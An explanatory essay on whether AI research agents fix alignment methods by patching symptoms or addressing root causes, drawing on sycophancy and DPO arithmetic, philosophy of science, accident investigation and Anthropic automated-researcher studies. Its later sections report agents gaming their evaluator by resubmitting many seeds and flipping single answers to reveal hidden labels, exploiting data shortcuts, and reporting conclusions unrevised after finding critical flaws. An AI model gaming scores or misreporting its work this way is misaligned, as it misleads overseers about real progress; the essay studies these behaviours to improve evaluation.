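# Patches and Root-Cause Fixes in AI-Written Alignment Research

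## AI research agents and the flawed safety methods they are asked to improve

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it read papers, propose an idea, write and run the code for an experiment, and report the result with little human help. AI companies and academic groups have begun to use such agents for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Much alignment work consists of improving safety methods, which are procedures for training, testing or monitoring a model, and these methods often fail. An agent asked to improve a failing method can patch each known failure, or it can look for the root cause and fix it. How much people should rely on these agents depends partly on which they tend to do, and the evidence on that is mostly indirect.

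### How training can teach a model to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To make it do so, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the kind of answer they want. This shifts the model towards answers like those. The examples may come from people, another model or the model itself.

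Preference training works from comparisons instead. The model writes two answers to one request, a rater (a person, or a model standing in for one) picks the better answer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. In the older version, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices and reward the first model for scoring well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and minimises this quantity over all the comparisons:

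loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, y₁ the answer the rater chose and y₂ the answer the rater rejected. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for whether either answer is true, so all its information about quality comes from the rater's choice.

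Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks a model for confirmation. Raters compare two answers, one that agrees warmly and one that corrects the mistake. If they pick the agreeable answer often enough, training makes the model more likely to agree, whether or not the user is right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this habit of agreeing with the user against the truth. A sycophantic model may accept a false premise, praise a weak essay because the author sounds proud of it, or drop a correct answer as soon as someone asks "are you sure?" Training on human approval relies on raters approving of true answers more than false ones, and it teaches the wrong thing when they don't. Sycophancy is a useful test case because its suspected cause is easy to state, while the causes of many other alignment failures are less clear.

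### Benchmarks and what they stand in for

Researchers use safety benchmarks, fixed sets of test situations with a rule for scoring the model's responses, to measure whether a change to training helped. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured sycophancy on test sets that cover factual answers, feedback on users' work and judgements about personal conflicts. They converted each score into the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), so a method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves half of the possible improvement. They then took the geometric mean across the test sets, which is zero if the score on any one of them fails to improve.

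A benchmark is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment research has to rely on proxies. Researchers who want to improve a model's skill at some task can usually test that skill, adjust the training and test again. A safety researcher wants to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful, but nobody can safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead use honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and someone then has to judge how much the results mean. Research on sycophancy involves two proxies, because training uses the rater's approval as a proxy for truth, and the benchmark score is then used as a proxy for honesty in ordinary use.

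A researcher who repeatedly changes a method and keeps whatever raises the score is hill-climbing, and may end up with a method that works on the benchmark but on little else. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which the researcher never sees while improving the method. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues held out a set of multi-turn conversations built on false premises. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows why such tests matter, because one of the two best methods that the company's agents found on chat tasks made results worse on coding tasks.

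A held-out test shows whether a gain carries over, but not which part of the method produced it. To find that out, researchers use ablation, which means removing one component and measuring again. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) applied it to models of human judgement that AI agents had built, some of them with notably more parameters than the models the agents started from. An agent rewrote each winning model so that every mechanism could be switched off separately, and the researchers then removed mechanisms one after another. In one case the first removal slightly improved the fit to human data, but much of the added complexity turned out to be needed. The number of parts in a method therefore doesn't show whether it is a collection of patches.

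### One cycle of a research agent

A model's scaffold is the software, instructions and tools that let it work as an agent. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) describes the common arrangement as a closed loop in which the agent proposes, executes and evaluates. The paper's minimal example is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, where an agent repeatedly modifies and tests a program for training a language model within a fixed computing budget.

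The alignment version, in the study by Chen and colleagues, has more steps. Four "librarian" agents first search the literature and write a shared survey, with an entry for each known method. Five research agents then work in parallel on one failure, such as sycophancy. Each agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes up the one it ranks highest as a short paper with a motivation, a training objective and a plan for the data. It must write the paper before it sees any result, so that it cannot invent a rationale afterwards. A separate model checks the code against the rules and the paper. The agent then trains the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and submits it to an evaluator, which returns the scores. It posts the result to a forum the other agents can read and starts again in a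 fresh session, with a memory file of what it has tried. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

The paper's motivation section is the only place in this cycle where an agent has to explain why a failure happens. A correct explanation doesn't raise the score, so an agent that misdiagnoses the failure still moves up the leaderboard if its method happens to work.

AI companies already use models in their own research. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that frontier models, the most capable of their time, now help develop their successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents automate a large amount of AI research and development inside the leading laboratories. This claim is second-hand and unquantified, and it covers far more than safety work. Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early stage of automated alignment research in which agents might optimise against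 alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs, while people choose the targets and decide what the evidence shows overall.

AI research agents are likely to be used more widely because they are much cheaper than people. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. Jaffe and Sherburn had models and human experts design experiments on machine-learning research problems, which a fixed coding agent then carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the strongest human attempts with less than half the computing time. However, those problems have clear scores and quick feedback, which safety researchers often lack.

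### A rule for each failure, or a reason for all of them

Suppose a developer tells an agent that the developer's preference-trained assistant is sycophantic and attaches three transcripts. The assistant endorses a false date in one, gushes over a bad poem in another, and abandons correct arithmetic in the third when the user objects. The agent could propose an instruction to check dates, some extra training examples with frank reviews of poems, and a filter that catches sudden changes of answer. These are patches, which suppress particular failures and leave their source in place. Each might work, but the raters would still reward agreement, so the model would still learn to agree in situations the transcripts don't cover. To attempt a root-cause fix, the agent could ask why one training procedure produces all three failures, trace them to the raters' preference for agreement, and propose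 that raters check claims before choosing or judge answers without seeing what the user believes.

Real proposals can be harder to classify. Chen and colleagues print a representative agent-written paper on sycophancy whose motivation section identifies the cause: models reverse correct answers under pressure because alignment training rewards agreement and does not reward holding a position. The proposed remedy is another round of DPO. The target model answers a question and receives a stock rebuttal ("Are you sure? I think it is …"). The same model then writes one continuation that stands firm and one that gives in, and training favours the firm one. This targets a whole class of failures, so it is broader than a rule about dates. But it leaves the original ratings unchanged, and the abridged recipe includes no step to check that the first answer was right, so it rewards consistency whether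 or not the answer is true. However, the agent was given a finished model and half an hour of training time, and it could not collect new human ratings.

### The missing direct test

In a direct test, researchers would give models a safety method with a known false assumption and a list of its failures, then ask for an improved method. Human researchers would do the same task for comparison. People would then label each proposal as a patch or a root-cause fix without knowing who wrote it. Searches of preprints and the wider web up to early December 2026 found no such study.

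*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, comes closest to testing whether AI proposes root-cause fixes or patches. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions. One sample question describes a failing method, in which tests of a model's defences against smuggled instructions keep giving high scores while new kinds of attack get through in real use. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals' quality from 1 to 5, but the rating form did not ask whether a proposal addressed the cause of a problem or its symptoms. Other models then predicted which of two proposals an expert preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts. Before discussion, the experts agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, close to chance, so a test that asked them to distinguish root-cause fixes from patches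 might also produce inconsistent ratings.

The forum post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* hid most of the experiments in four alignment papers, showed models the headline finding and asked them to guess the rest. The models' pooled guesses recovered every hidden claim of one paper and two of seven in another. A commenter objected to the small sample and to an error about which papers the models had memorised. Even without these problems, the experiment would test how well models plan support for a sound finding, which is a different task from repairing a flawed method.

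The remaining evidence is indirect and of several kinds. The closest in subject comes from experiments in which agents raise scores on alignment benchmarks. These experiments leave a written record of the methods the agents proposed (1,601 in Chen and colleagues' work), but the scoring rule does not take into account whether a method addresses the cause of a problem.

Studies outside alignment show how research agents respond when a project runs into trouble. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, compared two versions of an agent on twelve research topics. The version that only reflected on a failed experiment never went beyond a single generic "refine" step, while the version that had to weigh several explanations often changed the method or the experimental design. The difference may partly reflect what the simpler scaffold allowed. In *Can AI agents conduct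 open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled the engineering but could not find creative ways around the shortcomings in their own research designs. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found that in 82.5% of 800 runs the agent identified a critical problem in its own work and then reported the conclusion unrevised.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the prior work behind published papers in machine learning and natural science. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the central method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, and in 5.1% of the human ones. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) found that AI-written proposals rarely change the setting of the problem they address. Both results are consistent with a tendency to add to existing work, though combining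 two methods can also remove a false assumption.

Software is a cleaner analogy because a bug usually has a cause that someone can trace. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), repair agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 48.5% of faults unaided and 70.9% when given a diagnosis that traced the failure to its source. Much of their difficulty was probably in finding the cause, although the diagnosis also included information from tests that some of the agents never saw.

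Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models notice unsound designs by asking twelve models to judge real research proposals. The average false-positive rate was 74.0%, so the models approved most of the proposals they should have rejected. An agent that sees nothing wrong with a method has no reason to look for a faulty assumption in it. However, these models had to find the flaw unprompted, while an agent asked to repair a failing safety method already knows that something is wrong.

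## What makes a fix a patch or a root-cause fix

A safety method works only if certain claims about the world, called its load-bearing assumptions, are true. Preference training, for example, depends on raters approving of true answers more often than false ones. If a load-bearing assumption is false, the method fails in many different situations, and these failures are called a family because they share a cause. A patch prevents some of the failures in a family but leaves the false assumption in place. Several patches on one method are called a patchwork.

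A root-cause fix can make the assumption true, for instance by giving raters the time and sources to check what they read. It can also change the method so that it no longer depends on the assumption, for instance by rewarding answers to arithmetic questions only when they match a computed result. The definition doesn't depend on how well a fix works, so a root-cause fix may prevent only some of the failures, and a patch may prevent all of the few it targets.

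### Sycophancy in numbers

The DPO loss allows a small calculation. Suppose that a user says something false, that the model can give either a correct answer or an agreeable one, and that raters pick the agreeable answer with probability p. If training reaches the minimum of the loss, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

If raters pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and β is 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that agreed with false claims 5% of the time before training would do so about 75% of the time afterwards. If raters picked the agreeable answer only 40% of the time, the same training would cut the rate from 5% to less than 0.1%. Relying on this training to reduce agreement with false claims therefore assumes that p is below one half.

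*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older version of preference training.) The paper proves that sycophancy grows when agreeable answers are over-represented among the model's high-reward answers before RLHF, and it traces this to a bias in how people label the comparisons. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found evidence of such a bias in a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, where raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

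Suppose a developer responds with three patches. The first is extra training examples in which the assistant politely disagrees. These lower p for requests like the ones in the examples but leave it at 60% elsewhere. The second is a penalty on flattering phrases, which the model can avoid by endorsing the false claim in plain language. The third is an output filter that blocks sudden changes of answer. It acts after training, so the model is as sycophantic as before.

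The alternative is to change what training rewards. If raters check claims before choosing, or never see what the user believes, p should fall on every topic where they can check, not just the topics someone thought to list. It may not fall far enough. If p falls only to 52%, the factor is still about 2.2, and the model would end up agreeing with false claims about 10% of the time, which is twice its starting rate but far below 75%.

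The boundary between a patch and a root-cause fix isn't perfectly sharp. If the developer kept adding examples of disagreement until the examples covered every kind of request, this would change the reward almost everywhere, and the patch would be close to a root-cause fix.

### Two tests for a root-cause fix

A root-cause fix should prevent failures that nobody had listed beforehand. Testing this requires predicting new failures from the suspected assumption. If raters favour agreement, for example, the model would also be expected to approve a user's flawed business plan and accept an invalid proof that the user is proud of, even if no transcript of either exists yet. Changing how raters judge should make both failures rarer, while a filter for sudden changes of answer should affect neither.

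A root-cause fix should also let developers remove earlier patches. They can test this by taking the patches out one at a time and checking whether the failures come back. If the penalty on flattering phrases was only compensating for biased ratings, removing it should have little effect once the ratings improve.

Either test can mislead if used alone. A fairly broad patch can stop a few failures that nobody listed. For example, an instruction to check dates may also prevent some false place names. A patch that never worked can always be removed without causing more failures, and so can one of two patches that suppress the same failure. Developers therefore need to confirm that, without the fix, removing the patches brings the failures back.

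### How a patch can win on a benchmark

Suppose one flaw causes five equally common failures, and a benchmark covers three of them. A patch eliminates those three and leaves the other two unchanged, while a root-cause fix reduces all five by 80%.

| Change | Removed from the three failures on the benchmark | Removed from the two failures off it | Removed from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0% | 60% |
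| Root-cause fix | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both together | 100% | 80% | 92% |

The patch gets the higher benchmark score although it prevents fewer failures. The root-cause fix is better overall if it removes more than 60% of each failure, but it scores below the patch unless it removes 100%. An agent that hill-climbs on this benchmark will therefore keep the worse fix whenever the root-cause fix removes between 60% and 100% of each failure, not just at 80%. If the benchmark covered 90% of failures, that range would narrow to between 90% and 100%.

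A hidden test on one of the two missing failures would expose the patch, which would score zero on it. The effect on the overall score depends on how researchers combine the four test scores. With an ordinary average, the patch gets 75%, only slightly below the root-cause fix's 80%. With a geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used in their sycophancy experiments, the patch gets zero.

The example assumes that the five failures are equally common. If the two that the patch misses made up only a tenth of failures in real use, the patch would remove 90% of all failures and would be the better choice, at least until usage changed. A fix counts as a patch because of how it works, so a patch isn't always worse than a root-cause fix.

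The last row of the table shows that passing the removability test is a matter of degree. If developers install both changes and then remove the patch, a fifth of the three listed failures return, whereas all of them would return if the root-cause fix were not installed. A developer might therefore reasonably keep the patch.

### Ad hoc hypotheses in science

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. When an experiment contradicts a theory, scientists can nearly always rescue the theory by adding a hypothesis. Karl Popper accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the theory easier to test, so that the theory ruled out more possible results than before. He considered a hypothesis ad hoc if it only restored agreement with the data.

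One of his examples came from nineteenth-century physics. Physicists thought that light travelled through a motionless medium called the ether, so they expected the Earth's movement to produce an ether wind. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of one. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald each suggested that objects change their dimensions as they move through the ether, which would hide the effect. Einstein's theory of relativity later explained the same result without an ether and predicted many unexpected facts.

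Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued that we should judge a series of changes to a theory, since one theory on its own can't show progress. A series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if experiments confirm some of those predictions. A series that isn't both is degenerating. On this view, a theory explains a known fact only if it also explains a new one, which is very close to requiring that a root-cause fix prevent unlisted failures.

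Lakatos held that a novel fact has to be improbable given what people already knew, so someone who knows that one swan is white makes no progress by predicting that the next will be white. By the same standard, if a rule was written for a false date in a history question, it counts for little that the rule also catches a false date in a geography question. The unlisted failures should look unrelated to the listed ones to anyone who doesn't know the cause.

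The full essay, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, separates three meanings of "ad hoc", each of which has a counterpart among safety methods. First, a hypothesis may predict nothing new. The counterpart is a filter that blocks only the transcripts its designer saw. Second, a hypothesis may make new predictions that all fail, like a method that its designer expects to generalise but that fails a held-out test. FitzGerald's hypothesis was ad hoc in this sense, since later experiments quickly refuted it. Popper had wrongly called it untestable and later admitted the mistake. Third, a hypothesis may make new predictions, some of them correct, and still belong to what Lakatos calls a "patched up, arbitrary series of disconnected theories". The counterpart is a set of additions that each help a little on new cases but share no underlying idea.

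The pile of additions is the hardest to recognise, because it can pass the test of unlisted failures by accumulating small gains. Removing the earlier additions helps to identify it. If a single repaired assumption accounts for the gains, those additions should no longer be needed. In a patchwork, removing any piece brings back the group of failures that only that piece prevented.

Lakatos also explained why adding something to a theory isn't always a patch. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer keeps the theory and suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling on the first one, then calculates where it must be and builds a telescope to look for it. If the telescope finds nothing, the astronomer may propose that a cloud of dust hides the planet and send a satellite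 to detect the cloud. Each addition makes a risky prediction. If the small planet exists, adding it corrects the false assumption that astronomers knew every planet nearby.

Before fixing anything, the astronomer has to decide which assumption to blame. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of many assumptions is wrong, and it may be one that nobody wrote down. Lakatos's historical example is the chemist William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades on better purification. A generation after those attempts, physicists found that the error was in the unstated assumption that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two forms that behave alike in chemical reactions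 but differ in weight.

Researchers working on sycophancy face the same choice. The ratings may be biased, the model may have learned to agree from its pretraining text, or the benchmark's answer key may be wrong. Lakatos suggests replacing one suspect assumption, then another, then both, and keeping whichever version leads to the most confirmed new predictions. This is slow, but researchers don't have to guess at the start which assumption is wrong.

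He thought that verdicts of this kind usually come late. By the late 1920s physicists knew that energy seemed to disappear in a form of radioactive decay, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried it away. In 1936 Paul Dirac was still making fun of the particle as something postulated just to account for the missing energy. It looked like an ad hoc rescue, but it turned out to be real. A reader can check immediately whether an AI-written proposal implies anything about unlisted failures. Finding out whether the implication is true takes experiments, so any grade based on the text alone is provisional.

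### Complexity, overfitting and cheating

A root-cause fix can be more elaborate than a patch. Giving a model a one-sentence instruction not to flatter users is a patch, because the training that produced the flattery stays the same. A developer might instead build a system that extracts each factual claim from an answer, looks it up, hides the user's opinion and shows the rater a summary of the evidence. This is a root-cause fix because every part helps make ratings follow the truth, and removing any part makes the method worse.

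Working in small steps isn't patching either. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed point-like sun. Then he let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, and eventually included the planets' pull on one another. Lakatos points out that several of these steps weren't responses to any observation. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would have to replace them. An agent that improves a method in twenty small changes could be doing the same, if the changes follow from an explanation of why the method fails.

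Overfitting is easier to confuse with patching because both produce good scores that don't carry over. An overfitted method has adapted to accidental features of particular test questions, so it does worse on fresh questions of the same kind. In the five-failure example, the patch would score 100% on fresh questions about the three failures it covers and fail only on the other two kinds. A held-out test made of new questions from the same categories therefore catches overfitting but misses patches. To catch a patch, the test must include a category of failure that the agent has never worked on.

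An agent cheats when it knowingly gets a score without doing the task, for example by copying the answer key or editing the grading code. A patch, by contrast, removes some failures, and its designer may describe it honestly. Cheating and patching need different remedies, because tighter security around the evaluator would stop many kinds of cheating but not patching.

Layered defence looks like patchwork from the outside. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook observes that hospitals, power stations and transport systems accumulate backups, training and procedures, which stop most problems before they become accidents. Developers who add an output filter as a layer expect the model to fail sometimes and want to catch the failure whatever its cause. If they add the same filter and declare the model's sycophancy solved, they are mistaking a patch for a root-cause fix. How much a layer helps also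 depends on its assumptions. A filter trained on judgments from the same biased raters as the model would let through many of the agreeable falsehoods it was meant to stop. Whether combining imperfect measures can make AI safe is a broader dispute, partly because training may push a model to find ways around each one.

### Whether failures have a single root

Safety engineers strongly object to the phrase "root cause". Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that investigators who trace an accident backwards could always go one step further, so the event they call the root depends on where they stop. They may stop at something familiar, at the first thing they know how to correct, at the point where information runs out, or at an explanation that would not embarrass anyone. For example, the book cites a draft NASA procedure that defines the root cause as the first action in the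 chain that the organisation could have controlled.

Choosing a patch over a root-cause fix can leave a hazard in place. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and cut the control cables beneath it, but the pilot landed the plane. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974, the same sequence of failures destroyed a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people. The American regulator did not order changes that removed the hazard from every DC-10 until after this second accident.

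Cook goes further and calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. On his account, serious accidents in complex systems need several faults at once, none enough alone. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, had already described disasters as a combination of many such factors, each necessary and none sufficient. The 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal fits this description. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who washed out some pipes without a required safety disk in place. But the plant had also switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, raised the alarm temperature from 11 to 20 degrees, and relied on a gas scrubber and a flare tower far too small for such a leak.

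This is a good argument against blaming one person or one event, but a weaker one against the definition used here, which allows more than one assumption. Sycophancy, for example, may require two faults. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) derives it from biased feedback combined with a learner whose model of human preferences is too simple to represent what people want. If both are necessary, repairing either would prevent the failures, so there are two possible root-cause fixes.

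A failure can also have several causes that each produce it alone, and fixing one leaves the others in place. In the DPO calculation, perfectly balanced ratings multiply the odds by one, so the model still agrees with false claims 5% of the time, as it did before training. Repairing the ratings would not remove a habit learned from the original text. A fix for one of several causes should pass the test of unlisted failures on those its cause produces and fail on the rest, so testers need to know which cause produces which failures.

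Leveson's account of Bhopal also allows for deeper causes. Leveson complains that after a similar leak a year earlier, nobody found or fixed the "true root causes", in the plural. Managers had justified their budget cuts by saying the cuts didn't affect overall safety. Much seems to have depended on that assumption, and the fact that it was false explains several of the separate faults, though probably not the undersized equipment.

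Hospitals sometimes search for the root cause of an error and then act on something shallower. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a cataract operation in which the patient received the wrong lens. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better records, a poster and a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later, a different surgeon there chose and implanted the wrong lens. According to the article, investigators tend to settle for weak administrative measures such as reminders, and sometimes leave out causes that their organisation has no power to change.

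An agent working on a safety method can be in the same position. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, had no way to collect new human ratings. If only patches are available, the best proposal may be a patch. It still helps to know whether the agent found the cause and said it couldn't change it, or never looked for it, because people learn what to change later only in the first case.

It can also be hard to tell whether a cause really can't be fixed. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into training on comparisons, because a choice between two answers reduces everything a rater values to one bit, and that bit still reflects agreement with the user. The paper concludes that no amount of further preference data can remove the problem. That seems right for more ratings from the same people, which would only measure the 60% more precisely. But raters who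 check claims, or who can't see the user's opinion, might not favor agreement to the same degree. Even if they did, developers could stop relying on comparisons for questions whose answers they can verify.

The objection remains that a failure has causes at several levels, and nothing marks one of them as the root. For example, a model agrees with users because training rewarded agreement, training rewarded it because raters preferred it, and raters preferred it perhaps because they were in a hurry or because people like to hear that they are right. We can avoid this problem by calling a fix a patch or a root-cause fix only relative to a stated assumption and the family of failures that follows from it.

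Redesigning the DC-10's door was a root-cause fix if the faulty assumption was that a door which looks closed is closed. It was a patch if the faulty assumption was that nothing would open a large hole in the aircraft in flight, because a bomb or a cracked panel could still bring down the floor and cut the cables. In July 1975 the American regulator also addressed this wider assumption by requiring all wide-bodied jets to tolerate a hole of twenty square feet. Two people who disagree about whether an AI-written proposal is a patch may have different families of failures in mind, and they can find out by each writing down the assumption they think it should change.

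## What agents propose when they are scored on alignment benchmarks

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 show what research agents do when their ideas are selected by score. In the first, agents spent five days on one open research problem. In the second, they wrote 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures. Neither team tried to distinguish patches from root-cause fixes, but both tracked how complicated the methods became and how well the gains carried over. They also described several methods in enough detail to compare each with the assumptions it depends on.

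### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, using labels that contain mistakes they can't spot. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this problem on a small scale. A weak model (the teacher) takes the human's role and labels a set of examples, and a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels. Researchers then measure how close the student comes to what it could have achieved with correct labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

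Their score is called performance gap recovered (PGR). It is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when it matches a student that learned from correct labels:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80% of the time, these two scores, the study's main results, would mean student accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

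Ordinary training on the teacher's labels assumes that the labels are right, or at least that the student won't learn the teacher's mistakes. A root-cause fix would work out which labels to distrust, or rely on something other than labels. The best of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93, and it does some of both:

1. It runs each pair of answers through the student in both orders and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal activity, to find a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The probe learns without labels, so it can't tell which end of the direction means "better". The method picks the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
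2. It compares the probe's verdict with the teacher's on every example. If they agree, the example gets a high weight. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the example gets a weight close to zero. The method then redraws the training set according to these weights.
3. It trains the student once through the new set, showing each pair in both orders.
4. It makes small random changes to the student and moves towards the ones that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent. Consistency is 1 − |p − (1 − q)|, where p is the probability the student gives to the first answer being better, and q is the same probability after the answers swap places. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 scores 1. A student that gives 0.9 both times, because it favours whichever answer comes first, scores 0.2.
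5. It repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The first two steps address the doubtful assumption by identifying labels to distrust. The next two reduce a different error, judging answers by their position, and the last reduces noise. None of the five is an exception written for a particular failure. However, the fourth step's formula has no term for correctness, so a student that is confidently and consistently wrong gets the highest score. The write-up doesn't report how much each step contributes.

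Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, is closer to a textbook root-cause fix. It uses the teacher's confidence and the student's prediction to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, then replaces the label with a probability. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and runs this loop twice. The method no longer assumes that the labels are right, but it does assume that the student's predictions are useful before any training.

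That assumption failed when the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's initial preferences were too weak to use for correcting labels, so the gain on a held-out test was only half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly, because they only asked the model for an immediate choice between A and B. Whether or not they are right, a method that removes one false assumption can still fail in a new setting because of the assumption that replaced it.

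The researchers had worried that agents would raise the score by "stacking twenty tricks together". They tracked complexity using a rating by Claude and the number of lines of code and of pseudocode. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then stayed almost the same while PGR kept rising. The agents usually ran ablations as they worked and dropped most of the parts that did nothing. This is some evidence that they weren't only adding patches, which would have made their methods longer and longer, although an agent could also swap one patch for another without changing the length.

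The researchers tested whether two of the methods carried over to checking mathematical solutions and checking code. They allowed themselves to retune settings but not to add or remove parts. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code.

### Shortcuts in the data

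The researchers reserved mathematics and code for this transfer test because agents that worked on those tasks directly found shortcuts. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could label solutions by counting answers. For code, the researchers had collected solutions from several models so that one model's writing style wouldn't reveal which solutions were correct. The agents guessed which model had written each solution and worked out which models were more often correct, and they also ran the code.

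These shortcuts raise PGR without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Some also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had held out for testing, because those problems contained the same patterns. A held-out test from a similar source can therefore fail to detect that a method doesn't address the intended problem.

Agents exploited the scoring system too. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. They also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers patched some loopholes, and the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions made their test set essentially a validation set,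 which is used to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore probably somewhat overestimates performance on fresh data.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time, in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. The teams used the research cycle described earlier. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions.

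The agents' score was the geometric mean of c₁ to cₙ, the shares of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of the n benchmarks:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a method achieves 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third. Its ordinary average would be 40%, but its score is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3), which is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. The best methods scored as follows.

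| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
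| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source document doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
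| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's stated belief | 26% |

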